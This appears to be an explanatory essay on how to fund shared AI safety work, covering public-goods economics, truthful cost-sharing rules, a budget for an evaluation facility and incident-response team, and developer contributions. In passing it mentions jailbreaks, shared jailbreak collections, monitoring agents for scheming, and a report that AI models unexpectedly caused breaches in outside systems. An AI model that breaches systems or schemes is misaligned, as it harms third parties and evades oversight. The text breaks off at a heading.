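# Funding shared AI safety goods: who pays, by what rule, and whether the rule rewards honesty

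## What a shared AI safety good is and why it runs short of money

Some work that makes artificial intelligence safer benefits everyone who builds the technology or lives with it, whoever pays. For example, a laboratory might test new AI models for dangerous abilities and publish its methods, or a team might trace and contain accidents involving AI systems, much as emergency-response teams do for computer networks. Companies and governments may well want both to exist, but each does best if the others pay. Funding the work is therefore a separate problem from doing it. It requires deciding who should pay, how much, and by what rule, when only the payers know what the work is worth to them and they may gain by concealing it.

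Economists call problems like this public goods problems. "Public good" is a technical term that has little to do with whether a government or a company supplies the good.

### Public goods and club goods

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it. Rice is both. A streetlight is neither, since it also lights the way home for a neighbour who refused to help pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* describes a public good as neither rivalrous nor excludable. A club good, such as a film in a cinema, can serve many people at once but is excludable.

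| | One party's use leaves less for others | Many can use it at once |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can keep non-payers out | Private good: a week of machine time at a test laboratory | Club good: test results that only subscribers see |
| Nobody can keep non-payers out | Common resource: fish in the open sea | Public good: published test methods |

As the table suggests, a common evaluation facility (the test laboratory above) provides more than one type of good. Its machine time is a private good, and its findings are public or club goods depending on whether it publishes them. That is partly the facility's choice, but it also depends on technology. Radio broadcasts, for example, were a public good until it became practical to exclude listeners who had not paid. Exclusion makes it easier to collect money, but it is wasteful because, as Econlib's *Pure and Impure Public Goods* points out, an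 extra user costs nothing once a pure public good exists. With safety findings, the waste could be worse than an empty cinema seat, since the excluded developer may be the one whose next model causes an accident.

The incident-response team is a similar mixture. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions, counts incident-response protocols among the safety work with strong public-good traits, because any organisation can adopt a protocol without using it up. The specialists who carry it out can't be shared as freely, since two emergencies on the same night compete for the same people.

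### Free-riding

Free-riding means enjoying a shared good while leaving the cost to others. In an invented example, a facility costs $100 million a year. It is worth $60 million a year to developer A, $30 million to developer B, $20 million to developer C and $10 million to a small state, D. Together they value it at $120 million a year, more than it costs, so it is worth building. But no party would pay for it alone, because even A would spend $100 million a year to get $60 million in value.

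By the same sums, either C or D could stay out and the others could still fund the facility. Without D, the other three value it at 110, so D can stay out and hope that they go ahead. Without C, the others value it at exactly 100, just enough to cover the cost. But if C and D both stay out, the 90 that A and B would pay is too little and nobody gets the facility, even though C and D each meant only to save its own contribution. The facility can't go ahead without both A and B, but either of them can still understate how much it values the facility.

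The incentive not to contribute is even stronger in the smallest version of the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two neighbours who each value a radio station at 100, when the station costs 150. If both contribute, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one does, that neighbour pays the full 150 and loses 50, while the other gains 100. Each does better by not contributing, whatever the other does, so the station isn't built.

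### When the good comes in amounts

The facility is a yes-or-no purchase. An incident-response team is not, because its backers can always pay for more staff or longer hours. The economist Paul Samuelson supplied the rule for such goods in 1954, in a paper that ran, as Pickhardt (2009), in *Fifty Years after Samuelson's “The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure”*, recalls, to two and a half pages. Expand the good until the participants' marginal benefits (what each would pay for one more unit) add up to the marginal cost of that unit:

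MB(A) + MB(B) + MB(C) + MB(D) = MC

A person buying bread compares the price only with their own benefit. One more unit of a public good benefits everybody, so its cost should be compared with the sum of everyone's benefits.

Suppose response capacity comes in blocks that cost 20 each, and the four parties value successive blocks as follows.

| Block | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
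| 1 | 24 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 48 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 36 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 24 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

Buying three blocks gives the parties the largest combined net benefit, because the third adds 24 of benefit for 20 of cost and a fourth would add only 12. If each party decides separately, A buys one block and stops, because a second is worth 18 to A and costs 20. The others buy nothing, because even the first block is worth less than 20 to each of them. The parties end up with one block instead of three and forgo a net gain of 20. B comes out 12 ahead without paying anything, compared with 4 for A, which paid for the block.

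The result does not depend on these particular numbers. The textbook chapter *Public Goods* describes two people who divide their incomes between private spending and a shared good, each taking the other's contribution as given. Each gives until another dollar would bring them just one dollar of benefit. But the other person benefits from that dollar too, so when both stop giving, the next dollar would still yield two dollars of total benefit, or ten dollars if there were ten such givers.

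### What participants know, and what they say

A participant's valuation is the most it would pay to have the good. Its net value is that valuation minus its assigned share of the cost. If the four parties split the facility's cost equally, at 25 each, the net values are 35 for A, 5 for B, −5 for C and −15 for D. The group as a whole gains 20 from the facility, but C and D would each pay more than it is worth to them.

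Material payoff is what a participant gains from the good for itself, minus the money it pays. For a party that cares only about itself and pays only its share, this equals net value, and the figures 60, 30, 20 and 10 are best read that way. The two differ when a party also cares about others. Suppose a developer would pay up to 30 for the facility, 22 because it expects to avoid accidents of its own and 8 because its founders care about strangers whom an accident would hurt. At a charge of 25, its net value is 5 and its material payoff is −3. It would pay willingly, though the payment would look like a mistake to anyone who saw only its books.

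An administrator who knew the four valuations could charge in proportion to them. A would pay 50, B 25, C 16.7 and D 8.3, and all four would gain. But only the parties know their valuations, so the administrator has to ask. Suppose A answers 40 instead of 60. The reported total is exactly 100, so the facility still goes ahead, and A pays 40 rather than 50. But if B also understates and answers 20, the total falls to 90 and the facility does not go ahead. Samuelson foresaw that each person gains by pretending to care less than they do.

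Splitting the cost equally does not solve the problem, and it also gives some participants a reason to exaggerate. In *A Primer on Strategic Games*, Apt (2011) analyses a rule under which a project goes ahead if the reported values add up to at least its cost, and everyone then pays the same share. A participant who values the project above its share should report the entire cost, which guarantees the project. A participant who values it below its share should report zero. So A and B would each report 100, and C and D would report zero. The facility would go ahead, which happens to be the right outcome. But A would also report 100 if its real valuation were 35, and the facility would then go ahead even though it was worth only 95 to the group, less than its cost of 100.

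A scheme is truthful, or strategy-proof, if an honest answer is a participant's best answer whatever the others say. In symbols, write v for a participant's real valuation, r for any other answer it might give, s for the answers of the others, and u for what the participant ends up with, judged by its real valuation. The scheme is truthful if, for every participant,

u(v, s) ≥ u(r, s) for every r and every s.

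Because the condition must hold for every s, a participant in a truthful scheme need not guess what the others will say or whether they are lying. A weaker standard, truthful on average (economists say Bayesian incentive compatible), requires only that honesty be best in expectation, provided the others are honest too.

### Four tests for a funding scheme

1. Does it fund the good when the good is worth its cost, and only then? For a good that comes in amounts, does it reach the level that Samuelson's condition picks out?
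2. Does it reward honesty?
3. Does it cover the cost exactly? This is budget balance. A shortfall leaves the evaluators unpaid, and a surplus is money that participants gave up for nothing.
4. Would participants join freely?

Charging in proportion to reported value does well on everything except honesty, but its other results assumed truthful reports, so the failure on honesty invalidates those results too. Equal shares cover the cost but fail on honesty, and C and D would not join.

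Whether a participant should join depends on what it compares joining with. The usual test is whether each participant ends up at least as well off as it would be if the good did not exist. By that test, D should accept any charge up to 10. But nobody can exclude D from a public good, so D will compare joining with staying out while the others pay, and by that test any charge is too high. Turning the facility's findings into a club good removes the second comparison, but it denies the findings to some parties.

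No scheme passes all four tests in every case, so a designer has to choose which test to relax. Apt gives an example with a project that costs 30 and three participants who value it at 4, 3 and 22. The total value is 29, so the project rightly does not go ahead. Yet under the pivotal mechanism, the best-known truthful scheme, two of the participants must pay 5 and 6 and get nothing in return. Apt notes that every truthful scheme for such projects that makes the right decisions without outside money has this defect.

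### How far AI safety fits the model

Blomquist and colleagues make the fullest case that AI safety is a global public good. A developer pays for its own safety measures but cannot capture all the benefit. Knowledge of how to make models robust or read their inner workings tends to spread through open papers and open-source code, even where patents slow it down, and it protects people in other countries too. Because companies and countries can rely on one another's efforts, they all spend too little.

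However, a party with enough at stake may supply a public good alone, as A would if it valued the facility at 110. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might sometimes be in this position, but add that several powers acting separately could also speed up the race between them.

They also distinguish three ways in which effort turns into safety, each calling for different spending. Shared testing standards need contributions from nearly everyone. Monitoring is only as good as its weakest link, so additional money should go to the country with the least monitoring. A breakthrough in proving that software behaves as intended needs only one success anywhere, so it makes sense to concentrate that funding.

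Nobody has measured how large the shortfall is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that many harms fall on third parties and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Both points are plausible, but they describe incentives rather than spending. The previous edition (2025) acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking. The claim of underinvestment rests on theory and on the record of other industries.

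Not all safety work has this problem. A filter that stops a customer-service chatbot from insulting people protects the company that runs it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one company provides a language model and several competitors build products on it. Competition generally pushes the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model's provider may invest too little, because it does not receive the full value of what it adds. The benchmark here is industry profit, so the result does not show that product makers protect outsiders well enough. It does suggest that pooled money spent on their filters would partly pay for what they would have bought anyway. Facilities that serve the whole field and exploratory research are better candidates for that money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance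 Work?* (2025) singles out exploratory research as probably undersupplied, because it has large upfront costs and its results spill over to others.

Sharing safety research also carries risks, because some of it makes models more capable and a government may not want a rival to have it. Blomquist and colleagues treat testing protocols and incident response as separable from capabilities research, but not evaluation methods that themselves need sophisticated AI reasoning. A common facility might therefore have findings that it should not publish. They also warn that companies may do less research if everyone expects them to give it away.

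Their main worry is accountability. If safety is treated as everybody's good, no one in particular may end up responsible for it, even though a handful of developers and states build the most advanced systems and have most of the power to make them safe. The four-party example has the same problem, because it includes what the facility is worth to each party but not who made it necessary. Charging by benefit would make D, which builds no models, pay 8.3 for protection against risks that A, B and C create. Developing countries made a similar complaint in climate negotiations, which settled on the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities". In the example, A, B and C could pay 55, 27 and 18 and each still be slightly better off, with D paying nothing. If the three developers valued the facility at less than 100 between them, exempting D would require compulsion or outside money.

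## Deciding what to fund and what it costs

An evaluation facility and an incident-response team each include some parts that are public goods and others that are private goods, so a scheme that treats either one as a single purchase will probably pay for some parts with the wrong kind of funding.

### The parts of the two goods

An evaluation facility needs test suites (sets of tasks with a method of scoring them), secure access to unreleased models, computing power to run the tests, and expert staff to write the tasks and interpret the results.

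The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from a non-profit that large AI developers support, separates three activities that are easy to confuse. Information sharing is continuous and starts before anything goes wrong. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event. Incident response means containing and repairing the damage. A law that requires reports does not supply people who can act on them, so a scheme has to budget separately for a reporting channel, staff who decide which reports are urgent, a shared record of incidents and vulnerabilities, and specialists on standby.

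| Part | Does one party's use leave less for others? | Can the provider keep non-payers out? | Who benefits | Money that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published tests | Not at first, but exposure wears them out | No | All developers, regulators, the public | Taxes, gifts or a levy |
| Secret tests | Each use risks a leak | Yes | Whoever sees the results | Fees, if the results stay private too |
| Secure access | Yes | Yes, but the tested developer controls it | Evaluators and readers of their findings | Charges to the tested developer |
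| Computing | Yes | Yes | The party that orders the test | A charge per test |
| Expert staff | Yes | From their time, but not from what they publish | Clients and readers | A mixture |
| Reporting channel | Only when reports swamp it | Yes, but everyone then hears less | Anyone exposed to the same fault | Taxes, gifts or a levy |
| Triage staff | Yes | Yes | Those who report, and others at risk | A mixture |
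| Shared record | No | Until someone publishes it | Readers and their users | Fees for the private part, other money for public warnings |
| Standby capacity | Yes, when incidents coincide | In principle | The affected developer and the people at risk | Retainers and public money |

A levy here is a compulsory payment by a class of firms, set by rule and reserved for a stated purpose.

Membership fees work only if a member loses something by leaving. Suppose a shared record costs $3 million a year and five developers each value it at $1 million. If only members can read it, each will pay a fee of $600,000 and come out $400,000 ahead. If the operator publishes the record, each developer can cancel its membership and still get the full $1 million of value.

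It doesn't always make sense to exclude non-payers, even when it is possible. If the operator charges for filing reports, it will receive fewer of them, and paying members will miss warnings. A standby team could refuse to help a developer that hasn't paid, but if the incident is spreading, refusal would endanger the members too. The developer can foresee that the team will come anyway, so it has less reason to pay. Retainers can therefore fund help with incidents that affect only one developer, but they are a weak way to fund help in an emergency that threatens everyone.

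### The Frontier Model Forum as a club

In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell one another about certain dangers. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories: weaknesses, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards); threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Only the Forum's six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) take part. They may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, including planning for incidents and designing evaluations.

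The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that by February 2026, members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used these exchanges to develop guidance and test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms, but it doesn't count the items shared or attacks prevented, so outsiders can't check how large the benefit was.

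This is a club good, but joining takes more than money. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three criteria for membership: the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, a track record of safety, and a clear intention to contribute. The last criterion matters because members mainly contribute information, and a member could free-ride by learning about everyone else's weaknesses while revealing none of its own.

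Developers outside the Forum may learn about a jailbreak only when an attacker uses it. They also don't receive guidance and datasets that the Forum considers too sensitive to publish. The agreement also doesn't cover governments, academic researchers or companies that build products on the models. Leaving other developers out puts members at risk too, since an attacker who fails against a member's model can try the same trick on an outsider's, and the harm may reach people beyond the outsider's customers. The Forum plans to pilot sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies.

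Some findings should stay private, because a working jailbreak, for example, is useful to attackers. The Frontier Model Forum already separates public from private output. In testimony to a congressional subcommittee, its executive director described a public website alongside the private channel (Meserole, 2026). By the end of July 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports that anyone can read. For biological safety tests, the Forum has proposed three tiers of disclosure: to the public, to trusted experts, and to nobody outside the firm. A funder could use similar tiers to decide which findings members should pay for and which need funding from elsewhere.

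The Forum's existence is weak evidence of what firms will pay for safety alone, because it also serves their commercial interests. In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect rivals who train cheaper models on their outputs. Stopping this copying protects the companies' revenue as well as security.

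### Three ways contributions combine

The parts also differ in which of Blomquist and colleagues' three ways turns effort into safety. Write g for each party's contribution and G for the amount of safety that results:

- Contributions add up: G = g(A) + g(B) + g(C) + g(D).
- The weakest contributor decides: G = the smallest g.
- The best single effort suffices: G = the largest g.

Suppose the four parties from the earlier example contribute 6, 3, 2 and 1, and a donor has one more unit to give.

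| Rule | Safety before the gift | After giving the unit to A | After giving it to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions add up | 12 | 13 | 13 |
| The weakest decides | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The best effort suffices | 6 | 7 | 6 |

The value of incident reports is mostly additive. Readers learn something from each near miss, whichever firm reports it, although the tenth account of the same fault is worth less than the first. The free-rider problem applies in full, because each firm can read the others' reports while withholding its own.

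Protection against theft is closer to the weakest-contributor case. If several companies hold similarly dangerous models, a thief can choose the least protected one. Extra spending by the best-defended company then achieves little, and A may do better to pay for D's security than for more of its own. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI companies could defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two to three. It estimates that defence against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and need active government support. Much of the benefit of such defence goes to the public, so the companies have too little reason to pay for it.

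A test suite comes closest to the best-effort case. The biosecurity group SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions on practical problems in virus research, with a grant from a fund supported by developers and philanthropists. The test is available to safety teams, regulators and academics, and a second, nearly identical one would add little. With a good of this kind, everyone may wait for somebody else to produce it, or several parties may pay for the same work. A funder can avoid both problems by choosing one capable supplier. Test suites don't fit the best-effort case perfectly, though, because two independent tests may expose different weaknesses, and even the best test does not stay useful for long.

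### Why tests need constant replacement

The fullest economic account of why tests lose their value comes from Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. They write a model's score as

s = q + ξ + ε/B,

where q is its true quality, ξ is any systematic bias, ε is random error and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions tell current models apart. The variance of the random part is proportional to 1/B², so a benchmark that loses half its validity produces scores with four times the noise variance.

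Each question contributes to validity according to

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z).

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the ability of the best models. The function φ is highest when the two are equal, because a question that every model or no model can answer does not distinguish between them. The term z measures how exposed the question is, from 0 to 1, for instance through leaking into training data. In an invented example, suppose φ is 1 when difficulty matches ability, 0.5 when they are one level apart and 0 when they are two levels apart, and that the best models gain one level per generation. An unexposed question of difficulty 5 scores 1 while the best models are at level 5. One generation later it scores 0.5, or 0.25 if it is also half exposed. After two generations it scores 0, even if the facility has kept it secret.

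A developer that trains on a published benchmark's questions spoils them for everyone else, so the benchmark can be depleted like a fish stock in the open sea. This complicates Esposito and Zhang's description of a published benchmark as a textbook public good. Because secrecy slows the damage, they recommend keeping live questions secret while publishing who governs the test, how the questions are made, how evaluators are chosen and when old questions are retired. Outsiders can then judge the institution without seeing the answers.

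Validity next year is what remains of this year's plus whatever renewal adds:

B(next year) = (1 − δ) × B(this year) + A,

where δ is the share lost and A is the renewal. To stand still, a facility must set A equal to δ × B. If its tests lose half their validity in a year, it has to replace half its stock every year. The bill may also rise when the number of tests does not, because each replacement has to challenge a stronger model and fewer people can write it.

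The evidence for scarcity comes from pay records for more than 1,000 professionals on micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and evaluation. They earned on average about 15–25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and those in the upper quartile of task difficulty and credential scarcity earned 35–50% more. This supports the claim that hard questions are expensive, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that it doesn't show what a good question is worth to society. One platform's records also may not represent the people who write tests for dangerous abilities.

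Esposito and Zhang make the usual public-goods argument for public funding, that a private producer of tests spends too little on them because it captures only a fraction α of the benefit. Nobody has measured α, and they list it among the open questions. They want governments to fund evaluation the way the US funds its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and to give evaluators legal protection from the companies whose models they test.

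They add that firms gain from steering a benchmark towards their own models' strengths, and gain more as scores come to affect regulation and sales. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that, according to unnamed sources, the three companies hoped to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes it as modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American securities brokers. Such a body might solve the shortage of money but make it easier for the firms to shape the tests.

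### Paying responders between incidents

Responders have to be hired and paid before an emergency happens. The Frontier Model Forum notes that organisations cope better when they have already written playbooks, rehearsed how to escalate a problem and got to know outside helpers. This preparation costs money even in years without an emergency.

Suppose a team of 12 specialists costs $3.6 million a year and responds to four major incidents for three weeks each, or about 12 weeks of the year. Because the team costs the same however many incidents occur, each incident costs $900,000 if there are four and $3.6 million if there is only one. A charge per call-out would bring in the least money in the safest years, so an annual retainer or a fixed grant suits the work better.

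Even a team that is idle most of the time can be busy at the wrong moment. If incidents arrive independently at this rate, the chance that a new one begins while another is under way is

1 − e^(−12/52) ≈ 0.21,

or about one in five. The true figure could be higher, because a flaw in a widely used model might cause several incidents at once. A second team would help, but it would spend even more of its time waiting.

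Several 2026 proposals for the reporting channel and shared record are modeled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a type of body through which firms in one industry exchange warnings about attacks. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. The group ranked information and incident sharing second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness, and response playbooks third for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues credit the Forum with some coordination but see gaps in who takes part, how deeply it covers security and how much it supports day-to-day operations.

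Gekker and colleagues suggest supporting an AI version with membership fees, expected contributions and, in some cases, a duty to report incidents in return for access. The combination makes sense because a firm that pays its fees in full could still free-ride by keeping its own incidents quiet. The paper discloses that several of its contributors work for companies that sell AI security services. Those interests are more relevant to its proposals for security testing and audits than to its proposal for a sharing body with fees.

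A sharing scheme must keep the duty to report to fellow members separate from any duty to report to a regulator. The Forum warns that firms will share less if joining a scheme exposes them to regulatory reporting requirements. A scheme can reduce this risk by stating in advance which reports will go only to members.

Charging fees also doesn't settle who may join. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that the AI sharing centre in the US government's AI Action Plan is for critical-infrastructure sectors that use AI, and calls for one that includes frontier model developers and the operators of their data centres. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) calls for multi-year funding from outside the industry for independent monitoring, because industry funding would create a conflict of interest. The two positions are compatible if fees pay for services to members and outside money pays for monitoring them.

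Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that in August 2026, OpenAI and more than 130 companies called for a coordinated response effort after models from OpenAI and Anthropic unexpectedly caused breaches in outside systems. The appeal suggests that many firms want such an effort, but it does not show how much each would pay for it.

### An illustrative annual budget

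Some of these parts have published prices, and computing has the best records. In *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use websites, one pass through 300 tasks cost between $166 and about $800, excluding hosting, depending on the model and the software around it. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, 141 runs of the model Claude Opus 5 cost an estimated $770. A full run of *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on AI research tasks, could cost over $300 in model fees and about $360 in processor time. Long simulations in *FutureSim* (2026) cost $50–150 a run on cheaper models, and frontier models would likely cost far more. Repeated testing adds to the cost, since a development cycle can involve dozens of passes at a few hundred dollars each, according to *EarlyEval* (2026), a study of how to make such tests cheaper.

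The best available guide to the cost of writing a test suite is the size of a research grant. The AI Safety Fund, which supported the virology test, gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and just over $5.2 million to 11 in its second, an average of about $400,000 each. Some of those grants paid for other research, so the average is only a rough estimate. For a reporting channel and shared record, the budget below uses $3 million, the Forum's entire operating revenue for its 2025 financial year, although the Forum also does other work.

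The salaries and the costs of secure access are assumptions, as is staffing two triage desks around the clock. Each desk needs five people, because a week has 168 hours and one employee covers about 35 of them after leave and training.

| Item | Calculation | Basis | $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suites | 8 new suites × $400,000 | Price from grants; assumes 12 suites in use, each lasting 18 months | 3.2 |
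| Computing | 12 suites × 20 models × 25 passes × $800 | Price from *WebArena-Pro*; quantities assumed | 4.8 |
| Secure access | Lump sum | Assumed | 3.0 |
| Evaluation staff | 25 people × $300,000 | Assumed | 7.5 |
| Reporting channel and shared record | Lump sum | The Forum's revenue; assumes similar cost | 3.0 |
| Triage staff | 10 people × $300,000 | Assumed | 3.0 |
| Standby team | 12 people × $300,000 | Assumed | 3.6 |
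| Administration | One fifth of the total | Assumed | 7.0 |
| **Total** | | | **35.1** |

The assumed life of 18 months is how long models took to pass human performance on SuperGLUE, an earlier language benchmark, according to Esposito and Zhang. Administration made up 35% to 42% of the Forum's spending over two years. The table is based on the assumption that a larger body would spend a smaller share on it.

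About $24 million of the $35 million total is for items with no published price in the table, so the total is only a rough guide to size. It is about 12 times the Forum's 2025 revenue. Staff are the largest expense. If all 47 specialists were paid a further 50%, the top of the range in the micro1 records, the total would rise to about $44 million. Computing is the least certain item. At $166 a pass, the total would fall to about $30 million, but tests of dangerous abilities may involve much longer tasks than browsing websites, and at $8,000 a pass the total would be about $89 million.

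Computing and secure access account for $7.8 million of the $28.1 million before administration, and the facility could charge developers for both when they order tests. The standby team could bring in some retainer fees. Most of the remaining money pays for work whose results the facility might want to publish. The facility could try to cover that work by charging developers more for tests than the tests cost, but developers can buy computing elsewhere and run their own tests, which limits the mark-up they would accept.

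## Raising voluntary contributions from developers

If a facility and response team cost about $35 million a year, fees could cover part of that. The simplest way to raise the rest is to ask developers to donate it. They have paid for shared safety work before, though in much smaller amounts.

### What developers have given so far

The AI Safety Fund, which paid for the virology test, started in October 2023 with just over $10 million. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from four philanthropic donors: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The developers therefore gave only part of the total. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum after its founding, are not named as donors.

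The fund's first administrator was the Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit. In April 2024 it announced the first round of grants, worth $4 million, for researchers the fund had approached. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, they were to work on evaluations, benchmarks and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The grants paid only for research on models that developers had already deployed.

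The AI Safety Fund's open call for proposals on cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI agents closed in January 2025. In June, Meridian announced that it was shutting down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over the fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, published in December 2025, names 11 recipients that share more than $5 million and were chosen from over 100 proposals. They include Apollo Research, for software that monitors AI agents for signs of scheming, and SecureBio, for tests of whether agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm.

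The two rounds add up to more than $9 million. Unless the fund raised well over $10 million, it has at most about $1 million left, before administrative costs. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety and security research. It listed no refill of the fund in its updates between June 2025 and February 2026. Spread over the three years since the fund began, $10 million is about $3.3 million a year, less than a tenth of the illustrative budget.

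Developers gave more in March 2026 to a related cause, the security of open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. These donors belong to five corporate groups, because Microsoft owns GitHub, and Google and Google DeepMind have the same parent. AI tools now find flaws in open-source software faster than its maintainers can check the reports, and the grants pay for help with sorting the reports and fixing the flaws. The donors' products run on open-source code, so the grants don't show that they would pay as much for a facility that tests their models.

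### A fixed share of capital spending

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a much larger pool, the AI Assessment Fund. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres. The top companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would pay about $10 million to $50 million, roughly what an average company in the S&P 500 share index pays its auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, and the fund rather than the companies would choose and pay the assessors.

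The estimate applies the rate to all of a company's capital spending, although the proposal covers only spending on general-purpose AI. Large technology companies also build data centres for ordinary cloud customers, and Amazon builds warehouses, so the yield depends heavily on how much of the spending counts. The last row of the table doubles the top of Koivula and Tlaie's range.

| Annual capital spending | If all of it counts | If half counts | If a quarter counts |
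|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $10 million | $5 million | $2.5 million |
| $100 billion | $50 million | $25 million | $12.5 million |
| $200 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |

Even if only a quarter of its spending counts as AI development, one company that spends $200 billion would cover about 70% of the illustrative budget. Companies can clearly afford the contribution, but they would have good reason to minimise the spending they classify this way. The formula also misses developers that rent their computing. A developer of very capable models might own few data centres and owe almost nothing, while its cloud supplier owes a great deal.

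A harder problem is why a company would join at all. Suppose five companies each pay $30 million into a fund, and each gets $40 million of benefit from its work for the whole field. If one leaves, the fund shrinks by a fifth, so that company loses about $8 million of benefit but saves $30 million. To keep it in, the fund has to offer something that only members get. For example, if members get an independent assessment that makes customers and insurers trust their models more, and this is worth $25 million to the company, then leaving costs it $33 million and it does better to stay.

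Koivula and Tlaie hope insurers will eventually provide this kind of benefit by charging less to companies that undergo credible assessments. They acknowledge that this is difficult because AI accidents could cause losses in many places at once, and they think it would require strong liability laws. To start the fund, they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring its founding members together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's plan for the leftover money is much more modest.

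Antitrust law is another obstacle, because it restricts agreements between competitors. Koivula and Tlaie argue that an independent administrator, advised by industry and civil society, would help, citing Meridian's role in the AI Safety Fund as a precedent. But Meridian has closed, and a body whose members are AI companies now runs the fund.

The companies disagree about how serious the legal risk is. In September 2026, Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reported that Anthropic had proposed a limited government waiver to let AI companies coordinate on safety. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said the companies did not need one. They were discussing safety coordination in general, which could go much further than sharing the cost of tests. Joint funding does not by itself fix prices or limit what anyone sells, so it is probably one of the legally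 safer forms of cooperation.

The risk would grow if the contributors also decided which models were fit to sell. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, reports fears that the standards body Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open-source models. The companies have not settled who may join. A fund could reduce the danger by accepting any developer on the same terms and by leaving decisions about individual models to people the contributors do not control.

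### Pledges that bind only if the target is met

In the example of the five companies, a company gains by leaving because the fund carries on without it. A threshold pledge changes that by making the fund depend on the total promised. Each participant promises an amount by a deadline, and everyone pays if the promises reach a target, but nobody pays if they fall short. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) traces the basic design to a 1989 paper by Bagnoli and Lipman.

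The facility in the four-party example costs $100 million and is worth $60 million to A, $30 million to B, $20 million to C and $10 million to D. Suppose they pledge $50 million, $25 million, $16.7 million and $8.3 million, in proportion to those values. No party can gain by changing its pledge alone. Pledging more would only cost it money. If D withdraws, the total falls to $91.7 million, and D gives up a facility worth $10 million to save $8.3 million. If A cuts its pledge by even $1 million, the project fails and A loses a net gain of $10 million.

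But it is just as stable for everyone to pledge nothing, because no party will fund the facility alone and a smaller pledge on its own achieves nothing. A party that pledges alone gets its money back, so it loses little, but it also gains nothing. A company's lawyers and board have to approve a pledge, and a company that expects the others to stay out won't seek that approval.

The parties have plenty of room to haggle between these two outcomes. Any pledges that add up to 100 are stable, as long as nobody pledges more than its valuation. A could pay 40, B 30, C 20 and D 10, which would give the whole gain to A. Each party therefore wants to announce a low figure early and let the others fill the gap. If several do so, the campaign can fail even though all four want the facility.

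Developers also have to believe that the organisers will enforce the threshold. If pledges stop at 92, the organisers will be tempted to run a slightly smaller facility or hold another campaign. If D expects that, it can safely withhold its 8.3. A yearly budget makes this worse, since the organisers would have to threaten to close a working facility every year. Pledges that cover several years would mean making that threat less often.

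### Refund bonuses

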